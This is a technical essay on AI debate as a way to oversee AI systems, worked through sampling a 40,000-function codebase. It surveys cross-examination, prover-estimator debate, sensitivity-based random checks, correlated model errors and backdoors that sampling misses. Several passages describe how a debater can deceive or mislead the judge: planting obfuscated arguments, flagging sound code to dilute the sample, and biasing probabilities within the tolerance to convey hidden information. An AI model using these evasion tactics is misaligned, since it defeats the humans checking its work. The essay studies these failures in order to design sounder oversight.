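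Election officials have to convince the public that a draw is fair, and some use dice to do it. In Colorado, people at a public meeting take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a seed of at least 20 digits. Counties have to submit their ballot lists and voting records before the meeting. Officials then enter the seed into a published program that selects the ballots, and anyone with the seed and the lists can run it and get the same selection. Fuller and colleagues write that risk-limiting audits are typically designed so that outside observers can verify the outcome. Dice suit an election because anyone can follow the rolls without knowing what a hash is. Joint random numbers would be more practical for a company that trains AI systems on thousands of debates.

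### Letting B choose part of the sample

A purely random sample makes no use of what B knows. If B has studied the codebase, it may be able to show the judge the worst functions, and forbidding this would be wasteful. Auditors combine targeted and random selection when they test the largest items separately from the sample. All six firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues required or encouraged this.

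The judge can do the same with B's choices. Suppose B names 100 functions before the draw, and the judge inspects them all and finds 90 defective. The judge removes these 100 from the list, draws 200 at random from the remaining 39,900, and finds 4 defective. That is 2%, so the judge estimates that the rest of the codebase has 798 defective functions. Adding the 90 gives 888, or 2.2% of the codebase. If the judge had combined the two groups, the estimate would have been 31%, because 94 of the 300 inspected functions were defective.

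The first method is unbiased because each function that B chose counts only for itself, while each randomly drawn function represents about 200 others. The upper confidence limit for the whole codebase is about 4.7%, so A would still win. B's 100 choices could add at most 0.25 percentage points to the estimated rate.

The order of sampling and naming matters here too. If the judge drew the sample from all 40,000 functions first and B then named 100 others, the sample would already represent those 100. Adding the 90 defects to the estimate would count them twice, so the judge would have to leave them out.

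B may benefit more from using its choices to check the procedure. B can prove with one example that a function is missing from the list, an entry is duplicated or a file doesn't match its hash, and any of these faults could invalidate the whole sample. B could also use its choices to test a separate claim that one example can refute, such as that no function handling passwords is defective.

The judge can also use B's knowledge to steer the random draw, in the same way as an AI system's predictions. Suppose B flags 2,000 functions as suspicious before the draw. For each inspection, the judge flips a coin and picks at random from the flagged functions if it lands heads, or from the whole list if it lands tails. Each flagged function is now 21 times as likely to be drawn as each unflagged one. To correct for this, the judge counts a defective function that B flagged as about 0.095 of a defect,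 and one that B didn't flag as 2. The sum of these values, divided by the number of draws, is an unbiased estimate of the defect rate.

If the true rate is 2% and B has flagged all 800 defective functions among its 2,000, the judge needs only about one thirteenth as many draws as with plain random selection for the same precision. If B flags 2,000 sound functions to mislead the judge, the judge needs about twice as many draws as with plain random selection. The coin limits the damage because every function keeps at least half its normal chance of selection. B has a motive to mislead because A has to prove the claim, and a less precise estimate makes that harder. The judge could remove most of this advantage by planning for twice as many draws from the start, or by letting A flag functions as well.

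## If the opponent can point to an error, why sample at all?

B's knowledge can make a random draw more efficient, but it might also make the draw unnecessary. Suppose A has to label each of the codebase's 40,000 functions sound or defective, and labels 800 of them defective. If 3,200 are actually defective, at least 2,400 of A's labels are false, and B only has to show the judge one of them. The judge would spend 15 minutes checking that function, instead of about 32 hours checking a sample of 129.

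### How cross-examination works

In cross-examination, one debater writes out every step of an argument, the other names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe an early version meant to stop debaters from changing what their words meant halfway through a debate. They would save a copy of a debater whenever it made a statement, and the opponent could question the copy later. The copy wouldn't know what had happened in the debate since then, so it couldn't adapt its answer. In the codebase debate, B could ask two copies of A about the same function and show the judge any difference between their answers.

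In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that cross-examination can settle any calculation that the debaters have time to carry out (Theorem 5.3). It works as follows:

1. A writes out the whole calculation, including the human judgments it relies on.
2. B names a step that A got wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step. If the step is correct, A wins. Otherwise, B wins.

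The proof is short. If A's answer is right, A can write out a correct calculation, and B will have no error to name. If the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by redoing the calculation. Checking one step takes the same amount of human judgment however long the calculation is.

### Counting 40,000 labels with 21 bits

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge must read to always reach the right answer, provided the honest debater plays well. They represent a calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. A writes down the output of every gate, and B names a faulty one. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which takes log2(circuit size) + 3 bits.

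A circuit can count defects with full adders, groups of five gates that add three bits. If 1 means defective, a full adder turns the labels 1, 0 and 1 into 10, which is two in binary. Each full adder replaces three bits with two, so it takes almost 40,000 of them to reduce 40,000 labels to a 16-bit total. According to Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov (2025), in *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition*, such a circuit needs at most 5n − 3m gates for n input bits and m output bits, which is 199,952 here. Comparing the total with the limit of 2,000 adds very few gates, according to *Complexity of basic boolean operators for digital circuit design* (2026).

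The base-2 logarithm of 200,000 is about 17.6, so the judge has to read 21 bits. Goncharov and colleagues also found a circuit with about 180,000 gates, but the judge would still need 21 bits. In any debate, the judge would have to read at least 16 bits, because the answer can depend on any of the 40,000 labels.

The judge can read 21 bits or check an addition in seconds. If B disputes a label instead, the judge has to inspect the function, which takes 15 minutes and accounts for most of the time spent judging the debate.

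Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered a judge who reads at random and may be wrong up to a third of the time. This judge gains little because it must still read at least log2(n) − 3 bits, or 13 for the codebase. The proof uses pairs of cases that differ in a single entry, such as a codebase with 2,000 defective functions and the same codebase with 2,001. A random sample would almost certainly miss the one function that differs, so the result isn't an argument against sampling when the debaters' figures differ by 2,400 functions.

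### A perfect list and a perfect judge

Cross-examination, like the halving method for checking an exact count, lets B win because of a single error, even if the defect rate is far below 5%. If A mislabels one function in 10,000, it has less than a 2% chance of producing a perfect list. For a 95% chance, A could mislabel no more than about one in 780,000.

The rules could give A some margin for error by letting B challenge only the functions that A calls sound. A could then mark up to 1,200 doubtful functions as defective and stay within the limit of 2,000. But A would still lose the debate over one mistake among the other 38,000, even though that mistake would give the judge almost no evidence about the codebase as a whole.

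The judge also has to be right about the one function it inspects. The 2023 theorem assumes human judgment is exact, but B chooses the function and can look for one that the judge will get wrong. If the judge would wrongly judge one sound function in 1,000 to be faulty, the codebase contains about 39 functions that could win the debate for B.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for judgments that vary from person to person. A predicts what share of people would call the function defective, and if B objects, the judge collects opinions to test the prediction. The constants in their proof would require nearly 20 million opinions, even if changing every prediction by one percentage point could change the probability of the final answer by at most one point. They left open what happens when human judgment is wrong about some questions.

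Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate also assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They design proofs that need no opponent. The judge can spot-check the entries itself if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of them wrong, but it would have to check them all if the conclusion depends on every entry.

### Errors that neither debater can find

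B can redo A's additions in a fraction of a second, but to find a false label, B must recognise a defect that A may have missed or hidden. Suppose the program occasionally corrupts a customer's record. Both debaters know that some function is defective, but neither can tell which. If A labels every function involved as sound, B knows that one of the labels is wrong but has to guess which, and will probably name a sound function and lose.

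Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians knew was not prime, although nobody knew its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and splits the argument into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

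Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge would probably see through that example. Their trials with human debaters worried them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To defend a false answer, a debater picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then defends that claim in the same way. After repeated rounds, the argument has many steps and only a few errors, and neither debater knows where the errors are.

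The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. A dishonest opponent can always say that an honest argument probably contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater vouching for a complicated argument and the other doubting it, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

The 2023 protocol avoids this problem by making A write out the entire argument in steps that a person can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) considers this a significant sacrifice. For a large software change, A would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. A label list is much shorter, but enough only if the judge can assess each function without a long argument about the rest of the program.

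Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative in which B estimates the probability that each of A's claims is true. A then has to pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. B wins if neither debater can locate a flaw, so A gains nothing by hiding errors where neither can find them. But A can also lose with a correct argument if its conclusion is very sensitive to small changes in those probabilities. Three of the coauthors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

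Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. A claim about overall quality can meet the second condition. If A lists 800 defects and the true number is over 2,000, more than 1,200 of A's labels must be false. B can find a false label by checking labels at random, even if it has no other way to locate one.

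### Sampling only the disputed set

The judge can combine label lists with sampling by having both debaters publish a list before the draw. Suppose B marks 3,200 functions as defective, including all 800 on A's list. The debaters agree about 37,600 functions and disagree about 2,400, which form the disputed set. If q is the share of the disputed set on which B is right, and the debaters are right wherever they agree, then:

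true defect rate = 2% + 6% × q

The rate is above 5% only if q is above one half. The judge therefore draws functions at random from the disputed set and rules on each one. This is a worked example, not a published debate protocol.

Wald's sequential test needs an average of about 33 functions to tell q = 0.4 from q = 0.6 with a 5% risk of error each way. Here, the test gives one debater a point for each ruling, and the first to lead by 8 points wins. The lead has to be a whole number, which raises the average to 37. The table shows how this rule performs.

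| Share of disputed functions on which B is right | True defect rate | Average number of inspections | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 8 | 100% |
| 40% | 4.4% | 37 | 96% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 64 | 50% |
| 60% | 5.6% | 37 | 4% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 8 | 0% |

If the judge sampled the whole codebase instead, the same test would need about 1,700 to 1,800 functions to tell 4.4% from 5.6%. Only 6 random draws in 100 would land on a disputed function, and the two possible rates would differ by 1.2 percentage points instead of 20. Sampling only the disputed functions avoids this extra work. Election officials similarly save work by comparing paper ballots with the machine's records.

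A no longer needs a perfect list, since it loses at most one point for each wrong label. B could try to exploit this by marking 10,000 functions as defective. The disputed set would grow to 9,200, and B would need to be right on only 13% of it. But if the extra functions were sound, they would also lower the share on which B was right. Padding the list wouldn't change which debater deserved to win, but it could make a close case take longer to settle.

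### Errors that both debaters share

Medical researchers have used a similar shortcut to evaluate diagnostic tests. In discrepant resolution, they compare a new test with an existing, imperfect one, then apply a more reliable test only to patients on whom the two disagree. In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration advised against using the results to estimate accuracy.

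The guidance gives an example with 220 people. The two tests agree on 211 of them, and the reliable test agrees with the new test on 8 of the other 9. Adding the 40 people who test positive on both tests to the 6 disputed cases that turn out to be ill gives 46 ill people. The true number is 51, because 6 ill people tested negative on both tests and one healthy person tested positive on both. Checking the disputed cases shows which test is right more often, but not by how much. The FDA therefore wants researchers to check at least some of the cases on which the tests agree.

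In the codebase debate, the formula for the true rate would be wrong in the same way if both debaters overlooked the same defects. Suppose A is right about most of the disputed set and the formula gives 4.4%. If only 1% of the 36,800 functions that both debaters call sound are defective, the true rate is about 5.3%, and the judge has accepted a false claim.

Two AI debaters are likely to share some blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

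shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the codebase has 2,100 defective functions, or 5.25% of the total, and each debater honestly overlooks 20% of them. If their errors are independent, they both overlook the same 84 defective functions (4%). The judge could still find the other 2,016, which is enough to reject the claim. If the correlation is 0.3, they both overlook about 185 (8.8%). That leaves only 1,915 to find, so A would win even if the judge inspected the entire disputed set.

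A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. The average correlation was 0.25 for the models' answers and 0.28 for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the worst cases, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The tests paired each true claim with a false one, so the percentage would be lower for a codebase in which most functions are sound.

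Using debaters from different model families may not help much. With one kind of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes, and so do more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

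Adding more models also has a limited effect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with less than one item expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and found that model family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain the shared errors.

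The models in these studies had no incentive to disagree, whereas B wins by finding what A missed. B's incentive should reduce careless errors, but it won't help B recognise a kind of defect that neither model understands.

The judge therefore also has to sample the agreed functions. In 1998, Meier suggested the equivalent for diagnostic tests, and *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* shows how to calculate estimates and confidence intervals from such a design. It found that the design uses the extra tests efficiently.

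For the codebase, the second sample could easily be larger than the first. If B is right about 40% of the disputed set, 241 hidden defects among the 36,800 functions that both debaters call sound would push the rate over 5%. To rule that out, the judge would have to inspect about 450 of those functions and find no defects. Even with the 37 disputed functions added, that is less than a third of the number needed when sampling from the whole codebase, but the judge would also have to allow for chance in the disputed sample. If A is right about the entire disputed set, it would take 1,201 hidden defects to exceed 5%, and the judge could rule that out by inspecting about 90 of the functions both call sound and finding no defects.

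The judge can find some shared errors without inspecting any functions. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. In the codebase debate, the judge could ask fresh copies of A and B whether a function is sound and, separately, whether it is defective. But this test doesn't expose a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

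They also trained a detector to rank the claims that two models accept by how likely they are to be false. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a false claim above a true one up to 82% of the time, but on new datasets this fell to 64–66% (chance is 50%). A judge could use such a ranking to decide which agreed functions to sample more often, weighting the results as when B flags suspicious ones.

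## What does debate theory prove about random checks?

If B can't tell which labels on A's list are wrong, it can still check labels at random. In October 2026, Li and colleagues worked out how likely such a check is to succeed for any rule that combines many labels into one conclusion, and built a debate protocol on the result.

The main example is a claim that the judge would accept if a majority of published papers were correct and supported it. Debater A lists two thirds of the papers as meeting this standard. If the true share is no more than half, at least one sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2) are wrongly on A's list. That is a quarter of the list, so debater B has at least a 25% chance of picking a false entry at random, without having to suspect any particular paper. But if A lists only 50 of 99 papers, one false entry would remove the majority, and B would have to check all 50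 to be sure of finding it.

In the codebase debate, A labels 800 functions defective and 39,200 sound, so if the claim is false, at least 1,201 of the "sound" labels are wrong. Checking one "sound" label at random then has a probability of at least 1,201/39,200, or about 3.1%, of finding a wrong one. With 97 checks, which would take the judge about 24 hours, the chance of finding at least one wrong label reaches 95%.

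This test is fairer to A than a plain sample with no defects allowed, which A would usually fail even if its 2% figure were right. Here A has already admitted the 800 defects, so it always passes if its labels are correct.

### Fractional block sensitivity

A count gives every item equal weight, but some conclusions depend more on certain items than on others. Fractional block sensitivity extends the calculation to these cases by measuring how easily a few hidden errors can overturn a conclusion.

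A sensitive block is a set of labels whose reversal would change the conclusion. In the codebase, any 1,201 of the "sound" labels form a sensitive block. B doesn't know which labels are wrong, so it needs a way of sampling that has a reasonable chance of hitting every possible block. To find one, B gives each label i a weight tᵢ of zero or more and solves this problem:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

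subject to: the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. B picks each label with probability tᵢ/ρ. If A's conclusion is false, A's wrong labels form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the conclusion. The weights in a sensitive block add up to at least 1, so B picks a wrong label with probability at least 1/ρ.

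This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the goal and the conditions are all weighted sums. Every linear program has a counterpart, called its dual, with the same optimum. Here the dual gives a weight to each sensitive block S instead of each label:

maximise the sum of all the block weights w(S)

subject to: for every label, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1

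Li and colleagues use this second version as their definition. It describes the best way for A to hide errors. If A picks one block at random in proportion to these weights and gets exactly the labels in that block wrong, the conclusion is always false, yet each label has at most a 1/ρ chance of being wrong.

For the codebase, the best weights are 1/1,201 for each function that A calls sound and 0 for each one it calls defective. These weights add up to 39,200/1,201, or 32.6, and 1/32.6 is the same 3.1% as before. The table compares this result with those for other claims, assuming that B never checks the same item twice.

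| What A claims | Labels that must be wrong if the conclusion is false | ρ | Chance that one check finds a wrong label | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of papers support it, so a majority does | A quarter of A's list | 4 | 25% | 11 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, so a majority does | 1 of 50 | 50 | 2% | 48 |
| 2% of functions are defective, so the rate is at most 5% | 1,201 of 39,200 | 32.6 | 3.1% | 97 |
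| 4.9% of functions are defective, so the rate is at most 5% | 41 of 38,040 | 928 | 0.11% | About 2,680 |
| No function is defective | 1 of 40,000 | 40,000 | 0.0025% | 38,000 |

Random checks work well for the first claim but are almost useless for the last, because that claim requires every item to hold and a single wrong label anywhere can overturn it.

Suppose one item matters more than the rest, and the judge will accept the codebase only if the login function is sound and at most 5% of all functions are defective. The login function alone is a sensitive block, so B must give it a weight of 1. The other weights stay the same, and ρ rises only from 32.6 to 33.6. If A has lied only about the login function, B's check has a 3% chance of exposing the lie, compared with 1 in 39,200 if B picked evenly among the "sound" labels.

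### The protocol and its guarantee

The judge and debaters first agree on a rule for combining answers, a limit on ρ and a number of levels, d. The debate then runs as follows:

1. A answers the question.
2. A breaks its answer into smaller claims and labels each one true or false. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these labels into A's answer, A loses.
3. B calculates the sensitivity of A's argument. If it is over the limit, A loses.
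4. Otherwise, B picks one of the smaller claims at random, using the weights, and A has to defend its label by breaking that claim down in the same way.
5. After d levels, the judge checks the one claim that is left. A wins if its label is correct.

If A's original answer is false, A loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Whenever A defends a false label, at least one of its labels on the smaller claims must also be false, and B picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. If that happens at all d levels, the judge checks a false label and A loses. A can avoid this only by breaking a rule, which also makes it lose.

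With three levels and 99 claims at each, the full argument would contain 970,299 claims at the bottom level. If ρ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, so 191 debates give at least a 95% chance of exposing it. An honest A wins every debate if it can answer every claim correctly and find an argument within the sensitivity limit.

Debater B only has to understand how the conclusion depends on debater A's labels and doesn't need to know which labels are wrong, so A gains nothing by hiding an error where neither debater can find it. Nobody has to verify that B picked labels at random, because if all of A's labels are correct, A wins whichever labels B checks.

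The extra levels help less when a claim depends on all its parts. Suppose some functions are too complicated for the judge to assess whole, so A divides each into 20 parts. A function is sound only if every part works, which gives this level a ρ of 20. One check now has only a 0.15% chance of exposing a false claim about the codebase, and the judge needs about 1,950 checks for a 95% chance of exposing it. If each part takes a twentieth as long to judge as a whole function, the checks again take 24 hours in total. Dividing the functions saves the judge no time, but it may make them possible to judge.

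The sensitivity limit also means that A sometimes loses when its claim is correct. With a limit of 50, A can admit at most 1,225 defective functions, or 3.1%. If the true number is 1,900, the codebase meets the 5% standard, but A can't win honestly. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that when a conclusion depends on imprecise human judgments, changing a few of them shouldn't change the conclusion. That is sensible, but it puts the whole burden of a close case on A, so the tolerable rate and the sensitivity limit have to be set together.

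### A limit on every protocol

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can use. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − e in every case, B and the judge together need at least (1 − 2e) × ρ^d answers. For the codebase, with a 5% risk of error, that is 30 inspections, about a third of the protocol's 97.

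In the proof, errors are hidden as described in the dual. Suppose a codebase has 800 defects, and someone makes 1,201 more functions defective, chosen at random. Each inspection of a function that was sound before the change has a 3.1% chance of landing on one of them. After 10 inspections, the judge has at most a 31% chance of having seen any difference between the two codebases, even though they require opposite verdicts.

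Cross-examination needs only one ruling from the judge, however many labels there are. This is consistent with the limit, which counts B's work as well as the judge's. To name a wrong label reliably, B may have to work out how the judge would rule on all 40,000 functions. If B can do that with little work, the judge should let it point to the error, and use random checks otherwise.

According to the paper, there is little prospect of treating human judgment as anything other than a black box. Some of the strongest results in the theory of proofs look inside computer programs by using their code, but nobody has the equivalent for human judgment.

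### The cost of deciding on one wrong label

Checking 97 random labels raises the chance of detection from 3.1% to 95% only if the judge rules against A for even one wrong label. Suppose A honestly mislabels 0.5% of its 39,200 "sound" functions, or 196 of them. There are then 996 defective functions, about 2.5% of the total, and the claim is correct. But A has only about a 61% chance (0.995^97) of passing all 97 random checks, and it is certain to lose if B recognises one of the mistakes.

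Auditors avoid this problem by planning for some deviations. If the judge checks 250 random labels and allows up to 3 wrong ones, a codebase over the limit will pass about 5% of the time, while an A that gets 0.5% of its labels wrong will pass about 96% of the time. A plain sample needed about 390 functions to tell a 2% defect rate from 5% at similar risks, so the label list still saves work. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a rule that allows some wrong labels, but ordinary sampling calculations do when the argument has only one level. The judge would have to prevent B from choosing which labels are checked, for example by using jointly generated random numbers, because B could otherwise pick four that it knows are wrong.

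Strictness matters less when debates are used for training than when they decide a claim about one codebase. With one random check per debate, an A that defends a false claim loses at least 3.1% of the time, while the careless but honest A loses 0.5% of the time. Over thousands of debates, training would favour the honest A, but the difference is too small for the model to learn much from a few debates.

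### Prover-estimator debate

The same condition on sensitivity appeared in 2025 in prover-estimator debate, the format from Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which A bets against B's probability estimates. A's argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each label has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In the codebase, hidden defects that give each "sound" label a 3.1% chance of being wrong can make the conclusion wrong every time, so the smallest possible ρ is again 32.6.

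The estimates protect B from errors that neither debater can locate. Suppose A divides a claim into ten smaller ones. Exactly one is false, but nobody knows which, so B gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one A disputes is probably true, so B's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. A earns little because its reward depends on the size of B's error. If A does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point.

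An honest A needs protection too, because B could give false but mutually consistent estimates for several rounds. The available reward therefore grows by a factor of ρ each round. B must eventually either contradict itself or face the judge's ruling, and A's reward then outweighs its earlier losses. This protection also requires stability, because otherwise B could spread one large error over many claims, making each estimate only slightly wrong, and receive almost no penalty.

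These guarantees are weaker than those of the 2026 protocol. They hold only on average over many questions, so A might still win with a false answer to a particular question. B's winning strategy also depends on what A does, so developers would have to train B against each version of A. In the 2026 protocol, each debater has an honest strategy that works against any opponent and on every question.

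The computing needed for B's estimates also grows very quickly with q, the number of claims at each level. The bound in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten claims, so A could never present 40,000 labels at once and would have to arrange them in a tree. In the 2026 protocol, B solves the linear program instead. That takes one division for a simple count, but it could be a large calculation for a complicated rule with many kinds of sensitive blocks.

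### Spot checks without an opponent

Nothing in the 97-check calculation for the codebase requires an opponent, since the judge could pick the labels. The spot checks that Chen and colleagues proposed in July 2026 work this way. They apply when a calculation is robust, meaning that its result survives a share ε of wrong human answers. One version has four steps:

1. A writes down every question it would put to a person, along with the answer, and publishes a hash of the whole list so that it can't change any entry later.
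2. A gives a short cryptographic proof that its conclusion follows from the answers on the list.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and A reveals them.
4. The judge checks those answers and accepts A's conclusion only if all of them are right.

In the codebase, A's conclusion holds with up to 1,200 wrong labels out of 40,000, so ε is 3% and the judge checks 67 labels. If more labels than that were wrong, the judge would miss the problem up to 13% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes 99 checks.

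B therefore saves the judge two checks out of 99 in the other protocol, because B picks only from the "sound" labels. For a single long list in which every item counts equally, random checks need no second debater. B becomes useful when it has some idea where the defects are, or when some labels matter more than others. In the login example, one wrong label can reverse the conclusion, so the calculation isn't robust. The judge would have to check the login function separately and use random checks for the rest.

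Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust through repetition, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of careless answers, but it can't make a claim robust if the claim must hold for every item. If five people judged each of the 40,000 functions, just three wrong answers out of 200,000 could hide the only defect, if all three were about the defective function.

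Another protocol needs just one query when the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so a check at one random point almost always exposes a false version. A database can be converted into this form, but no one knows how to do the same for a person's judgment about code.

### When people disagree about an item

These protocols assume each item has one definite answer, but the 2023 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is for judgments that vary from person to person. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods, and states that 75% of people would agree the flaw is there. If B objects, A wins only if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

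The full protocol goes through a long chain of such questions:

1. A states the probability that a person would answer yes to the next question.
2. The debaters generate a joint random number between 0 and 1. If it is no higher than A's stated probability, the answer is yes, and otherwise it is no.
3. B can object to A's probability. If it doesn't, they move on to the next question.
4. If B objects, the judge collects r opinions on that one question. A loses if the observed share differs from its stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise wins.
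5. If B never objects, the answer at the end of the chain decides the debate.

The number of opinions depends on K, which measures how strongly the final answer responds to changes in the individual probabilities. With K = 1, shifting every probability by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point. The proof sets:

d = 150 × K, rounded up

r = 192 × d² × ln(100)

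For K = 1, d is 150, so the tolerance is 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points. Settling one objection then takes nearly 20 million opinions (192 × 22,500 × 4.605).

Part of this is because the proof uses a general inequality that is much looser than necessary here. The judge's estimate only has to be within 1/1,200 of the true share 98% of the time. By a standard approximation, that requires about 1.9 million opinions, which is still far too many. With 100 opinions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

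K = 1 is also too low for the codebase. Raising every function's chance of being called defective by just over 3 percentage points would push the total from 800 to above 2,000 and reverse the verdict, so K must be at least 30. At K = 30, the formula requires about 18 billion opinions on one function.

The theorem establishes that the number of opinions needn't grow with the length of the argument. That number depends only on K, so A could write out a million steps without adding to the judge's work. But nobody could use the constants in the proof to design a real check. The paper also has a version of the proof in Lean with different constants, and it recommends trusting those in case of doubt.

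### Bias within the tolerance

A test with a tolerance can't penalize A for deviations smaller than the tolerance. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) proved in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that, in the protocol for uncertain judgments, A can shift each stated probability by up to 1/(16d) in a direction of its choice with almost no effect on its chance of winning. For K = 1, that is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

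They worry about what else A might convey while winning honestly. In their example, A has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and does so with true evidence chosen to suggest that poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge never asked about the cause, and the verdict on safety is correct. In the formal model, the amount A can reveal about such a hidden matter grows with the number of questions times the square of the bias.

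At a bias of 1/2,400, this product reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million questions, so 40,000 questions would probably reveal very little. But the bias is this small only because the judge collects millions of opinions. If a test with fewer opinions let A shift each probability by one percentage point, the product would reach 1 after 10,000 questions.

The same trade-off affects a count. If A lowers its stated chance of a defect by 1/2,400 for each of the 40,000 functions, the expected total falls by only 17. If A can lower each chance by a full percentage point, the total falls by up to 400. That is a third of the gap between A's 800 and the limit of 2,000, even though no single statement would fail the judge's test.

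Holland and colleagues propose that B should also be able to challenge the average of A's deviations over the last W questions. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, while a steady bias doesn't, so the test can use a tolerance that shrinks with the square root of W. A window of 256 questions would catch a bias of 1/(16d). A biased A would then win less than 1% of the time, compared with at least 60% for an honest A with a correct claim. The judge would have to collect opinions on every question in the window, which adds even more work to an already impractical test. A could probably evade the test by alternating the direction of its bias in a fixed pattern, because the deviations would cancel in both an average and a count while the pattern could still carry information.

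### Experiments with language models

No published experiment appears to have tested Li and colleagues' protocol, Chen and colleagues' spot checks or the protocol for uncertain judgments with language models. Most experiments have tested ordinary debate, in which the judge reads arguments without any random sampling, and even those results are mixed. Elasky and Nakasako paired stronger debaters with weaker judges from the same model family on coding and reasoning tasks. They found no meaningful improvement over consultancy, in which one model argues its case without an opponent.

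Extra rounds of argument may help a weak judge. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. When A could reply to B's criticism, training a model on this judge's verdicts gave nearly the same accuracy as training it on the verdicts of the normal judge, which read the criticism but no reply.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the only direct test of prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. A and B started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. A divided claims about the answer into smaller ones, B estimated their probabilities, and larger commercial models acted as judges, ruling on the final claims by majority vote. Training lasted up to 100 batches of debates. The researchers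 trained B after every batch to bring its estimates closer to the judges' rulings, and trained A on its rewards after every fifth batch.

Neither model learned much. B's accuracy stayed around 60%, A's average reward was mostly negative, and A behaved almost the same as the original model. Models with three billion and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate, A's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and B's estimates stayed near 50%.

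Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not just one of scale, because good incentives in theory don't guarantee that models will learn to follow them. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the models were very small by 2026 standards, the debates were short, and none of the tests included a deliberately hidden flaw, which is the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The results do show that, in practice, A must be able to divide a claim into parts that really support it, which is an assumption of the theorems. Otherwise, the judge can't learn anything about the whole claim from a ruling on one part.

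## Which defects can a sample miss?

A codebase could pass every test described so far and still contain a backdoor, hidden code that lets an outsider take control. One backdoor among 40,000 functions adds only 0.0025 percentage points to the defect rate, so it almost never affects whether the rate is above 5%. But it could do more harm than all the other defects combined. A sample of 59 functions, which is enough to rule out a 5% defect rate if all are sound, would include the backdoor only 0.15% of the time. The judge would have to inspect 38,000 functions, which would take 9,500 hours, to have a 95% chance of including it.

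### How nuclear inspectors plan for a few hidden defects

The judge needs fewer inspections if there are several backdoors. Suppose the judge draws n of the N functions, and d backdoors lie at random places in the list. The chance that any one of them is outside the sample is 1 − n/N. The chance that all of them are is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk and solving for n gives:

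n = N × (1 − risk^(1/d))

The formula slightly overstates the number, because each backdoor outside the sample leaves one fewer unsampled place for the next. The table applies the formula to the codebase at a 5% risk.

| Backdoors among 40,000 functions | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 59 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 31,056 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10,355 | 1.5% |
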